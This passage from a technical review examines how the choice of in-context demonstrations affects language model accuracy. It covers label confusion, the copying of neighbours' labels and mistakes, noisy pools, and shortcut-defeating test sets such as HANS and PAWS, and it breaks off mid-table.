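The method also takes many more model calls than simply asking. With 20 animals and five questions, the model has to answer each question about each animal, which takes about 125 calls per round instead of one. For programs, running the code replaces most of those calls.

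### Bayesian choice of questions in 2026

Several 2026 papers also use expected information gain, but to choose questions or experiments rather than demonstrations from a pool. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model proposes a limited number of questions, and a separate calculation scores them against a weighted set of hypotheses. In a simulated shopping task, where the hypotheses were the products a customer might want, this led to more informative questions and a better chance of finding the right product. The list of products was fixed, so it always included the intended answer.

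*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trains one model to estimate how likely a scientific hypothesis is and another to predict the outcomes of experiments, then uses both to choose the experiment with the highest expected gain. This method yielded more information per experiment than the alternatives in two of three scientific domains and tied with the best alternative in the third.

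Other researchers train a model to ask informative questions without doing the calculation each time. Results differ on how well this skill transfers. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports transfer to new domains and to a different kind of information-gathering task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models on questions from a Bayesian program that maximises expected gain and found no such transfer to tasks left out of training.

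Kobalczyk and colleagues' method doesn't determine whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) addresses the first problem with two training rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate model with fixed weights assigns to the correct answer. The other rewards asking when a request is ambiguous and penalises mistakes about when to ask.

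### Confusion between labels

A model may know what the task is but be unable to decide between two labels for a particular query. Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, designed a selector called Ambig-ICL for this situation. It needs a labelled pool and works in four steps:

1. Give the model the task definition and the query without demonstrations, and note the two labels it considers most likely.
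2. Rank the pool by similarity to the query, and keep only examples whose correct label is one of those two.
3. Of these, keep the examples that the model gets wrong without demonstrations.
4. Of these, keep the ones for which the model's wrong answer is the other label of the pair.

The first four or eight examples that remain go into the prompt. For the query "Ok! I like making friends", from a dataset of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels, the model was uncertain between "love" and "joy". Ordinary retrieval found four comments about friends or parties, only one of which was labeled "love" or "joy", and the model wrongly answered "joy". Ambig-ICL supplied examples of both labels, and the model correctly answered "love".

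The researchers tested two sizes of Flan-PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, on this dataset, film reviews with five levels of sentiment, and sexist comments in four categories. The table shows the average improvement in F1 over ordinary retrieval from adding each filter in turn.

| Filter | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Label is one of the two | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| Model also gets the example wrong | +3.3 | +1.1 |
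| Wrong answer is the other label | +3.9 | +1.4 |

The smaller model scored 1.3 points higher with no demonstrations than with retrieved ones, so retrieval was a weak baseline for it. Compared with using no demonstrations, the full method gained 2.6 points on the smaller model and 3.3 on the larger.

Ambig-ICL works only if the correct label is one of the two labels. For the larger model, this was true in 88% of cases on both the sexism and film-review data, but in only 62% on the emotion data. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (Gao, 2024) reports a later test by Xu and Zhang, in which Ambig-ICL averaged 71.3 on five datasets, compared with 69.9 for KATE and 67.4 for random choice. On one of the five, a dataset on sentiment in poems, Ambig-ICL scored 67.7 and KATE scored 73.2. Gao suggests that the model may have chosen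 the wrong pair because the prompt did not define the labels.

Confusing the labels "love" and "joy" is different from being unsure whether the task is to identify positive reviews or reviews about films. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the prompt defined the task, and the examples helped to show where one label ends and the other begins. In the review pool, the task is unknown and the only labels are 0 and 1. Every review has one of those labels, so the first filter excludes none of them.

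The second filter could be useful, though, if the model made its predictions with the ambiguous demonstrations in the prompt. A model that follows "about a film" gets A, B, C and D right and only E and F wrong, so its errors are the disambiguating examples. When the pool already has labels, checking where the model fails may be a simple way to find examples that contradict its current rule, without listing any rules. Someone would need to check the errors, because they would also include mislabelled examples.

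Ambig-ICL may also help for the simpler reason that its demonstrations more often have the same label as the query's correct answer. On average, 44.2% of them did, compared with 30.9% for ordinary retrieval, and Gao and colleagues attribute much of the method's success to this. But matching labels can't explain all of it. With the smaller model and four demonstrations, adding the second and third filters raised F1 on all three datasets, even though matching labels became less common on each.

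## When the model copies a similar example's label or mistake

A model can answer correctly by copying a demonstration's label if that label is also correct for the query, as it was for many of Ambig-ICL's demonstrations. Copying causes errors if the demonstration is mislabeled, or if the demonstration and the query are similar but need different answers.

### Random labels on random demonstrations

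At first, the labels in a prompt hardly seemed to matter, so copying them didn't look like much of a risk. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 randomly drawn demonstrations for each of up to 26 tasks, then replaced every label with one picked at random from the task's allowed labels. For nearly all models, scores fell by no more than five points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

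They ran each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label y with the highest P(y | x), the probability of the label given the text x. The channel method picks the label with the highest P(x | y), the probability of the text given the label.

When there are two possible labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance, so making every label wrong is a stronger test. Doing this lowered the performance of GPT-J, a 2021 model, by nearly 10% on classification, but on multiple-choice questions the model kept 97% of the benefit of having demonstrations.

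Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Swapping the inputs for sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly through features like these, and much less by pairing each input with its correct label. That is plausible for sentiment or paraphrase tasks, which a model has largely learned in training, but it might not hold for a task whose rule appears only in the prompt.

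### Close neighbours make the labels matter

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison using nearest neighbours in place of random demonstrations, with GPT-J on three collections of reviews. Random labels again lowered accuracy only slightly with random demonstrations, but substantially with nearest neighbours. They called this the copying effect, in which a model's answer is strongly biased towards the label of any demonstration that closely resembles the query. In one of their examples, the query says that a player may be cool but isn't worth the price, and one demonstration says that a player is not worth any price. When that demonstration's label changed from "great" to "terrible", the model's answer did too.

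One experiment measured the effect by putting the query itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label, and counting how often the model gave that label.

| Label on the identical demonstration | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

GPT-J tended to repeat the label it was shown, so its accuracy on the two-label reviews was 90.8% with the correct label and 26.1% with the wrong one. With ordinary random demonstrations, it was 84.4%.

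Repeating the label of an identical text is sensible if the labels are reliable, so these figures show how strong the tendency is without showing that it is a fault. They also come from the channel method, in which the label precedes the text. The models assigned a higher probability to the review when it followed the same label as in the demonstration, which may not work in quite the same way as generating a label after a familiar text.

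Margatina and colleagues ran a similar test to see whether developers could retrieve similar demonstrations from unlabelled text and assign them random labels, instead of paying for real ones. Random labels lowered performance sharply on almost every dataset they tried. One exception was RTE, which tests whether one sentence implies another. The results show that models use the labels of similar demonstrations, but not whether they copy one neighbour's label or learn something more general from several neighbours.

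### Two ways to weaken copying

Lyu and colleagues had a particular reason to suppress copying. Their method builds demonstrations for a task that has no labelled examples at all, by taking sentences from a large collection of raw text and giving them random labels. Similar sentences show the model what kind of text to expect, but copying their labels amounts to guessing. They made two changes:

- **Adjacent sentences.** The selector finds the sentences nearest to the query, then uses the sentence next to each one in its original document. These usually come from the same kind of text without resembling the query so closely.
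- **Synonym labels.** If the model must answer "great" or "terrible", the demonstrations say "good" or "bad". They still convey the meaning of the labels but contain no word that the model could repeat as its answer.

The table gives average scores with the channel method. Where demonstrations are used, there are 16. The raw text covered the subjects of six of the datasets but included no dedicated source of film reviews.

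| Demonstrations | GPT-J, six datasets | GPT-J, three film-review datasets | GPT-NeoX, six datasets | GPT-NeoX, three film-review datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 51.3 | 43.7 | 48.1 |
| Random sentences, random labels | 60.7 | 62.9 | 50.5 | 52.7 |
| Nearest sentences, random labels | 58.5 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Adjacent sentences, random synonym labels | 65.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 60.2 |
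| Random training examples, correct labels | 67.9 | 72.6 | 65.9 | 72.1 |

With GPT-J, the nearest sentences did worse than random ones, even though the labels were random in both cases. The gap was largest on the product reviews from the copying test, where the nearest sentences scored 62.1% and random ones 77.8%. GPT-NeoX did better with the nearest sentences, so their relevance seems to have helped that model more than the copying hurt it. The two changes together helped both models a lot, bringing results on the six datasets within about three points of those with real labelled examples.

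Drawing 16 sentences at random from the 4,096 nearest also worked well, which suggests that distance from the query matters more than adjacency. Random words worked better as labels than the original labels, and synonyms worked better still. Synonyms helped most with the nearest sentences and least with adjacent ones, as expected if choosing adjacent sentences and replacing labels with synonyms reduce the same effect.

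Neither change is obviously useful when the pool's labels are correct. A close neighbour's label may then be good evidence about the query, and suppressing copying discards that evidence.

### How attention could copy a label

Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It consists of many parallel units called heads. At the point where the model must answer, a head computes a list of numbers q, and it has two further lists, kⱼ and vⱼ, for each earlier position j. It gives position j the weight

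aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d),

where d is the length of q, and passes on the weighted sum Σ aⱼvⱼ. Suppose that q reflects the text of the query, and that kⱼ at a demonstration's label reflects the text just before it. Labels that follow similar text then get the largest weights, and vⱼ carries those labels forward. For "The soup was wonderful", most of the weight would go to the 0s after the two soup complaints in the review pool.

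Some of this account has direct support. Lyu and colleagues describe work by Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found attention heads that look for earlier tokens similar to the current one and copy whatever came next. When Lyu's team switched off the heads most responsible for copying, accuracy rose for every way of choosing sentences. The gain was largest with the nearest sentences and smallest with adjacent ones. It was much smaller when the labels were synonyms. It remains a conjecture that these heads match whole reviews to similar ones, not just tokens to similar tokens.

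Copying also seems to involve many more than a few heads. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which every demonstration is correct, but copying and following the rule give different answers. In one prompt, a made-up word takes the ending *-il* for "small" or *-or* for "big", then *-um* for "one" or *-nak* for "many". The demonstrations cover three of the four combinations, including *zud-or-um* for "big one", and the model has to produce "big many" for the new word *wug*. The rule gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*.

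They measured each model's preference as

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / [p(copied answer) + p(rule's answer)].

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three fell between. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. Switching off sets of five attention heads that favoured the copied answer weakened the preference for copying but didn't remove it. Blocking the model's access to the closest example's ending had a much bigger effect.

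In a smaller model, training ten heads to ignore that ending didn't make the model produce the right answer, but training on artificial documents that define endings and include questions about them worked. A model therefore needs to be able to combine information in the prompt, which it doesn't learn by suppressing the copy.

*Contrast Matters* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on prompts containing only similar examples increased blind copying in a controlled test. The effect was less consistent on real data, where some inputs have no close neighbours.

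### Worked solutions that pass on their mistakes

A demonstration for a reasoning problem usually includes a worked solution, so the model can copy a faulty step as well as a wrong answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. To avoid writing solutions by hand, they had text-davinci-002 generate them after the instruction "Let's think step by step", then used them as demonstrations for other questions.

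On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic problems, the model got 128 (21.3%) wrong without demonstrations. When given eight demonstrations per question, it still failed on 46.9% of those 128 problems if the demonstrations were similar questions, compared with 25.8% if they were random ones.

In one problem, a chef has cooked eight of 15 potatoes, and each takes nine minutes. The question is how long the rest will take, and the correct answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The retrieved demonstrations were potato problems with other numbers, and their machine-written solutions all gave the time to cook all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. The model made the same mistake and answered 135. With random demonstrations, it answered 63, even though one of them also contained an error.

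Results on other datasets suggest that the faulty solutions caused the harm, not similarity alone. On GSM8K and AQuA, two sets of mathematics problems with solutions written by people, similar questions worked slightly better as demonstrations than random ones.

| Demonstrations | MultiArith, machine-written solutions | GSM8K, human-written solutions | AQuA, human-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
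| Random questions | 86.2% | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| Similar questions | 82.8% | 48.0% | 39.7% |

Mistakes also tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of question. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the MultiArith problems into eight clusters of similar questions, the model got 52.3% of the questions in the worst cluster wrong. A selector that retrieves neighbours for a question in that cluster can fill the prompt with the same mistake. Their method, Auto-CoT, avoids this by taking one question from each cluster. It starts with the question nearest the centre and moves outwards until it finds one with at most 60 tokens and a solution of at most five steps.

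If all the errors lay in one cluster, at least seven of the eight solutions would be correct. (The paper gives 7/8 as a lower bound on the chance that all eight are correct, but a 52.3% error rate in that cluster would make the chance about 48%.) Auto-CoT scored 92.0% on MultiArith, against 91.7% with handwritten solutions. Its score fell little when half of the demonstrations were wrong, whereas demonstrations from the query's own cluster lowered accuracy more as the errors increased. Some of its lead over random choice may come from its preference for short questions and solutions, since long ones more often contain mistakes.

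When the demonstrations are spread out, some of them will have little to do with the query. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, tried to improve the solutions in the demonstrations. Their method starts much like Auto-CoT. It then has GPT-3.5-turbo write a new solution for each demonstration, one at a time, with the others as examples. After a few rounds, the solutions follow a common pattern. With four rounds and a larger starting set, the method averaged 82.0% on ten reasoning datasets, compared with 79.2% for Auto-CoT.

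They report that, with these refined solutions, accuracy on mathematics rose as the demonstrations became more like the query, the opposite of what happened with Auto-CoT. This is limited evidence for choosing similar demonstrations, because random ones did best after a single round of refinement. The experiment also doesn't show whether rewriting helped by removing errors or by making the layout consistent.

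Demonstrations can lower accuracy even when their solutions are correct. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models trained to reason at length, with up to 32 billion parameters. As demonstrations, they retrieved similar problems with high-quality solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%.

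Wang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to copied steps, but their main example is doubtful. In one demonstration, the digits 1 to 8 are split into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model's answer then states that, in a number divisible by 22, the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The researchers call this a misapplied idea, but it is correct if the number uses each digit once, because the two sums total 36 and divisibility by 11 forces them to be equal.

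Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the model reasoned with the demonstration in view, then wrote its final answer with only the question and its own reasoning. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model still did worse than with no demonstration. It worked better to have the model first note how the demonstration's problem differed from the new one, extract a general strategy, and then solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME from 34.0% without demonstrations to 48.0%.

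The main experiment had no random demonstrations for comparison, so any long solutions might have done similar damage. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) does connect the problem to similarity. It found that retrieving similar questions helped on tasks without reasoning but failed on reasoning tasks, where two questions can look alike but need different procedures.

### Wrong labels in the pool

Real demonstration pools contain mistakes, whether people or models labelled them. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) corrupted a share of the outputs in six datasets where the answer is free text or code. The errors were either irrelevant, meaning outputs from a different task, or plausible, meaning wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote to fit the question.

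In one example, the query is about the smallest units of living things, and the demonstration is about the smallest unit of an organ. Llama-2-7B repeated the demonstration's answer whether it was "cells", "tissues" or "Earth".

The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were exactly correct, averaged over the six datasets. The diverse selector is the determinantal point process described earlier, and the last row adds a remedy explained below.

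| Selector | No errors | 20% irrelevant | 40% irrelevant | 60% irrelevant | 60% plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.9 | 30.6 | 22.4 | 14.4 | 27.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.6 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 30.1 |
| Diverse | 43.0 | 34.7 | 25.9 | 14.9 | 29.7 |
| Nearest neighbours with replacement | 42.2 | 40.1 | 34.7 | 26.9 | 34.2 |

On average, nearest neighbours beat random choice by nearly seven points with a clean pool but by only one point with 60% irrelevant errors. On GeoQuery the order reversed, with nearest neighbours falling from 44.2% to 10.0% and random choice from 28.0% to 14.1%. Accuracy with random choice also fell sharply across the six datasets, so copying from near neighbours can't fully explain the drop. An answer from another task probably misleads the model about what sort of output to produce, even if the demonstration is nothing like the query.

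The contrast was clearer in classification. With GPT-Neo on film reviews and news topics, wrong labels barely affected accuracy when demonstrations were chosen at random, but clearly lowered it when they were chosen by nearest neighbours or by the diverse selector. This fits the results of Min's and Lyu's teams, because a wrong label is still one of the allowed labels and does most harm when the model copies it.

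A selector can try to filter out the errors. Gao and colleagues compute the perplexity of each chosen example, input and output together, and compare it with that of its four nearest neighbours in the pool. They compare neighbours because a hard question with a correct answer can have higher perplexity than an easy question with a wrong one. If the example's perplexity is among the higher ones in this group of five, the selector replaces the example with the closest neighbour whose perplexity isn't. As the last row shows, this reduces performance very little on a clean pool and recovers much of the loss on a corrupted one.

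The filter favors outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. This could be a serious drawback when the model tends not to follow the intended rule. If a user wants reviews sorted by subject, the correct label for "A dull film" is 1, but a model that tends to label by sentiment may give that label a low probability. The filter could then discard the examples that would show the model to sort by subject rather than sentiment.

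*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2024) corrected the labels instead. A version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on a clean tenth of the training data, read ten retrieved demonstrations together and rewrote their labels. On a two-label dataset of hateful tweets, GPT-Neo's score with nearest-neighbour demonstrations fell from 65.7% to 50.3% as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to half. With corrected labels, the scores were 64.2% and 64.0%. When half the labels in a two-label task are wrong, they give no information about the right answer, so a model that copied them would score about the same as the uncorrected 50.3%.

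### One example that follows another rule

A demonstration with an error can mislead a model even if it isn't especially similar to the query. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses two tasks that models can do only by learning from the demonstrations. In one, the model must work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for, and in the other, what made-up words mean. The researchers then changed one demonstration to follow a different rule, such as multiplication when the others used addition.

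This lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by as much as 58, in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy still fell with eight demonstrations, seven of which supported the right rule. Under the Bayesian formula from earlier, with each label 90% reliable, seven examples against one should give odds of 9⁶, or about 530,000 to 1, in favour of the majority. Yet when the conflicting example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed that example's rule. On the arithmetic task, it did so in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

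These results probably differ from Min's because the models in Min's experiments could use what they had already learned about sentiment or paraphrase, while here the demonstrations were the only source of the rule. A few wrong labels therefore do the most harm in tasks where the model depends heavily on demonstrations.

Jiao and colleagues also found that the models' middle layers contained traces of both rules, and that a preference for one appeared only in the late layers. Some attention heads in the early and middle layers gave disproportionate weight to certain prompt positions and were highly sensitive to errors there, which may explain why the same error did more damage in some positions than in others. Late heads shifted support from the right rule to the wrong one. Switching off five to ten of these heads improved accuracy by up to a relative 11%, but by only 1 to 2% for Qwen3-4B,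 so most of the problem remained.

### When copying helps

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the model copies its nearest demonstration's label on a share c of queries, and answers the rest by its own judgement with accuracy a. If that demonstration has the query's correct label a share s of the time, then

accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × a.

Copying therefore helps when s is greater than a and hurts when s is smaller. In Lyu's test with demonstrations identical to the test input, s was 1 with correct labels and 0 with wrong ones. GPT-J's accuracy was 90.8% in the first case and 26.1% in the second, and the difference gives c, about 65%. c should be lower when the texts are only similar.

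The value of s is high when new questions are near-duplicates of ones in the pool, or when the encoder places texts with the same label close together. A vote among the neighbours of queries with known answers gives a rough estimate of s. In the review pool, s is 0 for "The soup was wonderful" because both of its nearest neighbours are complaints.

Labelling errors in the pool lower s, the share of retrieved neighbours whose label matches the query's. In a two-label task where a share n of the pool's labels is wrong, s falls to s(1 − n) + (1 − s)n. For example, if 95% of neighbours would match with correct labels, only 77% match when a fifth of the labels are wrong. Copying the neighbour's label would then lower the accuracy of a model that is 85% accurate on its own, whereas with correct labels it would raise it.

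Whether copying helps depends as much on the model's own accuracy as on the retriever. A strong model can usually judge the sentiment of a film review more accurately than it could by copying the labels of similar reviews. But it may do little better than guess when sorting complaints by a company's private scheme, and copying the labels of similar complaints would then be a clear improvement if those labels were right for the new complaint 70% of the time.

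## Whether selected examples help on tests built to defeat shortcuts

On ordinary tests, a model can often get the right answer by copying labels or using spurious cues, so a higher score doesn't show that a selector made it follow the intended rule. Diagnostic test sets give better evidence because a known shortcut fails on them. In the best-known sets, the model judges whether one sentence implies another or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

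### HANS and PAWS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS test set to catch models that answer "implied" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second, as in the pair "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". HANS also tests two narrower versions of this shortcut. In one, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, as "the lawyer danced" is in "The senator near the lawyer danced". In the other, it is a complete clause from the first, as "the actor slept" is in "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

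HANS has 10,000 pairs for each version of the shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer on exactly half of them. A model that relies on it completely therefore scores 50% overall, with nearly 100% on one half and nearly 0% on the other. BERT came close to this pattern after fine-tuning on MNLI, an ordinary inference dataset. It misclassified every pair with a swapped subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

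Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could label those correctly by using another shortcut based on negation.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) did something similar for paraphrases in *PAWS*, which includes the pair "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" They used a program to swap words within real sentences and a language model to filter out results that sounded unnatural. For part of the data, they also translated sentences into German and back, which usually produced true paraphrases. Five people then judged each pair.

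About 31% of the PAWS pairs based on Quora questions are paraphrases. BERT scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but only 33% on the PAWS pairs, roughly what it would get by answering "yes" every time. Answering "no" every time would score about 69%, so a score in the sixties doesn't show that a model understands word order. Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training data raised its PAWS score to 85% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

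Counterexamples can therefore correct a model in training, but a prompt has room for far fewer of them.

### What random demonstrations achieve

Even with random demonstrations, models that learn a task from a prompt do better on these tests than fine-tuned BERT did. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, 16 random demonstrations from ordinary data. It scored 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS. In paraphrase detection, it scored 83.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 73.7% on PAWS, where a fine-tuned BERT scored 40.1%.

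The HANS average doesn't show that the model still does poorly on some pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On such pairs, it scored 96.9% for plain word overlap, but 53.7% for unbroken runs of words and 42.2% for complete clauses. On pairs where the shortcut works, it scored at least 84% for all three.

Increasing the number of demonstrations from four to 16 also lowered accuracy on PAWS, from 80.5% to 73.7%, while raising it on ordinary Quora pairs from 78.2% to 83.5%. Perhaps the additional pairs taught the model to treat shared words as a sign of paraphrase, although a general shift towards answering "yes" would have the same effect.

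### Retrieval on ordinary and adversarial data

He, Wu and colleagues (2023) test selectors most directly, in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*. They gave models eight demonstrations from SNLI, another ordinary inference dataset, and tested them on SNLI and seven adversarial sets. One of the seven is HANS, and others test negation or cues in the second sentence that give away the answer without the first. For ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool models, the demonstrations came from ANLI's own training data.

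The table shows accuracy for GPT-3.5-turbo and Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, both from 2023. Set-BSR is the selector that chooses examples to cover the query's tokens.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5-turbo, SNLI | GPT-3.5-turbo, adversarial | Zephyr, SNLI | Zephyr, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.9 | 61.4 | 67.1 | 57.2 |
| Nearest by embedding (cosine) | 75.0 | 58.1 | 77.0 | 55.6 |
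| BM25 | 71.4 | 56.0 | 70.1 | 53.7 |
| Set-BSR | 77.4 | 59.5 | 79.9 | 59.7 |
| Random, with explanations | 75.5 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 63.7 |

Choosing the nearest examples by embedding helped both GPT-3.5-turbo and Zephyr on SNLI but hurt both on the adversarial sets. BM25 did worst on the adversarial sets, scoring 5.4 points below random choice with GPT-3.5-turbo and 3.5 points below with Zephyr. Set-BSR did best on SNLI with both models. On the adversarial sets, it scored 2.5 points above random choice with Zephyr but 1.9 points below with GPT-3.5-turbo.

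The smaller differences may be partly due to chance. Scores with random demonstrations had standard deviations of 0.4 to 3.4 points across four draws on each dataset.

The gap between a selector's ordinary and adversarial scores is a poor measure of harm, because it can widen even when both scores rise. Set-BSR raised both of Zephyr's scores but widened the gap from 9.9 points to 20.2. He and colleagues emphasise this gap and suggest that selection overfits to ordinary data, but the adversarial score alone is a better guide for someone who expects adversarial inputs and is deciding whether to use a selector.

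The average score counts ANLI's three rounds separately, so ANLI makes up a third of it. If retrieval helped on ANLI, where the pool matched the test, its losses on the other six sets must be larger than the table suggests.

### Why retrieval might hurt

At least three explanations fit these results, and the study can't separate them.

BM25 picks examples that share words with the query, and the models may have copied the labels of those examples. These examples may mislead the models on a diagnostic set, where shared wording is often a poor predictor of the answer.

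The pool may also contain few counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues expected any inference dataset written by crowdworkers, such as SNLI, to have the same shortage as MNLI. Pairs with full word overlap make up less than 1% of MNLI, so eight random demonstrations would rarely include one. A retriever that favoured such pairs would fill the prompt with them, and about 89% of these pairs support the shortcut. If it drew eight independently, about 40% of prompts would contain no counterexample. It isn't known whether the retrievers in this study favoured such pairs.

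The third possibility is that the retrieved examples had unbalanced labels. If most of the examples retrieved for a query are labelled "implied", the model may predict that label more often, whatever the sentences contain.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) provide evidence on this last point in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo with demonstrations from IMDB film reviews and tested it on other film reviews, Yelp business reviews and Amazon product reviews. One of their selectors retrieves the nearest neighbours separately for each label, which keeps the labels balanced. The table shows accuracy with 12 demonstrations. The last two rows use edited pairs, a method covered in the next subsection.

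| Demonstrations | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.6 | 91.0 | 85.4 |
| Nearest | 96.3 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| Nearest within each label | 96.3 | 91.0 | 84.4 |
| Random edited pairs | 95.4 | 94.4 | 90.8 |
| Nearest edited pairs | 96.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 |

Ordinary retrieval scored 7.2 points lower than random choice on Yelp and 3.8 points lower on Amazon. Retrieving within each label eliminated the loss on Yelp and most of it on Amazon, so unbalanced labels seem to have been the main problem. The losses from ordinary retrieval were much larger than what Xiao and colleagues found when they changed the source of the pool.

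Yelp and Amazon are new domains, though, not tests built to defeat a shortcut. For natural language inference, Fan and colleagues drew demonstrations from SNLI and tested on MNLI. Nearest neighbours did between 0.7 points worse and 2.3 points better than random choice. A study by He and colleagues used the same pool and a version of the same model, but retrieval hurt performance on its adversarial sets. The harm therefore probably comes from something particular to those sets, not just from using SNLI examples on other data. The two studies used different encoders and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

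A multilingual study offers a partial check on the missing-counterexample explanation. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested retrieval on PAWS-X, a version of PAWS in several languages. The demonstrations came from PAWS-X too, so the pool contained plenty of pairs with similar words and different meanings. With four demonstrations, choosing the nearest examples changed accuracy, compared with random choice, by these amounts:

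- GPT-3.5: −2.07 points
- Llama 2-Chat: −1.71
- GPT-4: +0.07
- XGLM: +0.24
- Llama 2: +2.35

GPT-3.5's loss was the largest for any model and task in the comparison. The pool contained counterexamples, so a lack of them can't explain the loss. But the effect is small and its direction varies by model. Llama 2 did better with retrieval, while the version Meta trained for chat did worse.

### Putting counterexamples in the prompt

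If ordinary examples don't stop a model from using a shortcut, the obvious remedy is to add examples that contradict it. Fan and colleagues used pairs of examples in which an editor had made one from the other by changing as few words as possible to reverse the label. For example, "I like this movie, I never get tired of watching it" becomes "I hate this movie, I am very tired of watching it".

Such a pair excludes many rules at once. Let x be the original and x′ the edited text, and suppose that a rule r uses only features that the edit left alone. Then

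r(x) = r(x′), although y ≠ y′,

so the rule must be wrong about one of the two. Nobody has to list the possible shortcuts beforehand, as the information-gain method of an earlier section requires.

The six-review pool contains a pair like this. Review A is "A wonderful film" with the label 1, and E is "A dull film" with the label 0. Both are about films and neither mentions soup, but their labels differ, so together they exclude the "about a film" rule and the soup rule. These two demonstrations exclude more wrong rules than the four that similarity or coverage selected. But they don't exclude a rule about the edited words, such as "1 if the word *wonderful* appears".

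In Fan and colleagues' tests, random edited pairs beat random ordinary demonstrations by 3.4 points on Yelp and 5.4 on Amazon, and made almost no difference on IMDB. Each dataset had 500 test reviews, so the gains amount to 17 and 27 more correct answers. Label balance may account for part of the gain, because edited pairs always have balanced labels and the study didn't test random ordinary demonstrations with deliberately balanced labels.

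Fan and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5-turbo four demonstrations and asked it to write the instruction behind them. The nearest examples led to surprisingly poor instructions, while edited pairs led to much better ones than random or nearest examples did. A typical mistake was to describe the task as judging reviews of comedies, when comedy was only an accidental feature of the examples.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested a more extreme version, in which a demonstration is an edited copy of the query. It describes this as a test of whether models would wrongly repeat the copy's label, as the copying effect predicts, but they mostly didn't. On SNLI, adding the copy to 16 random demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 83–84% to 85–88% and left GPT-4's at 91–92%. On a task about grammatical constructions, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 54% to 87%.

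This isn't a practical selector, because writing a copy with a different label requires knowing the query's answer. With two possible labels, a model could also do well by giving the label the copy doesn't have.

In an experiment from the same paper, each prompt contained eight HANS pairs of one grammatical type, all labelled "not implied", and eight ordinary SNLI pairs labelled "implied". The HANS pairs are counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, but they also support a new shortcut, that pairs of this grammatical type are always "not implied". The table gives accuracy on 2,000 balanced test pairs of the same type.

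| Type of pair | GPT-3.5, no demonstrations | GPT-3.5, counterexamples | GPT-4, no demonstrations | GPT-4, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
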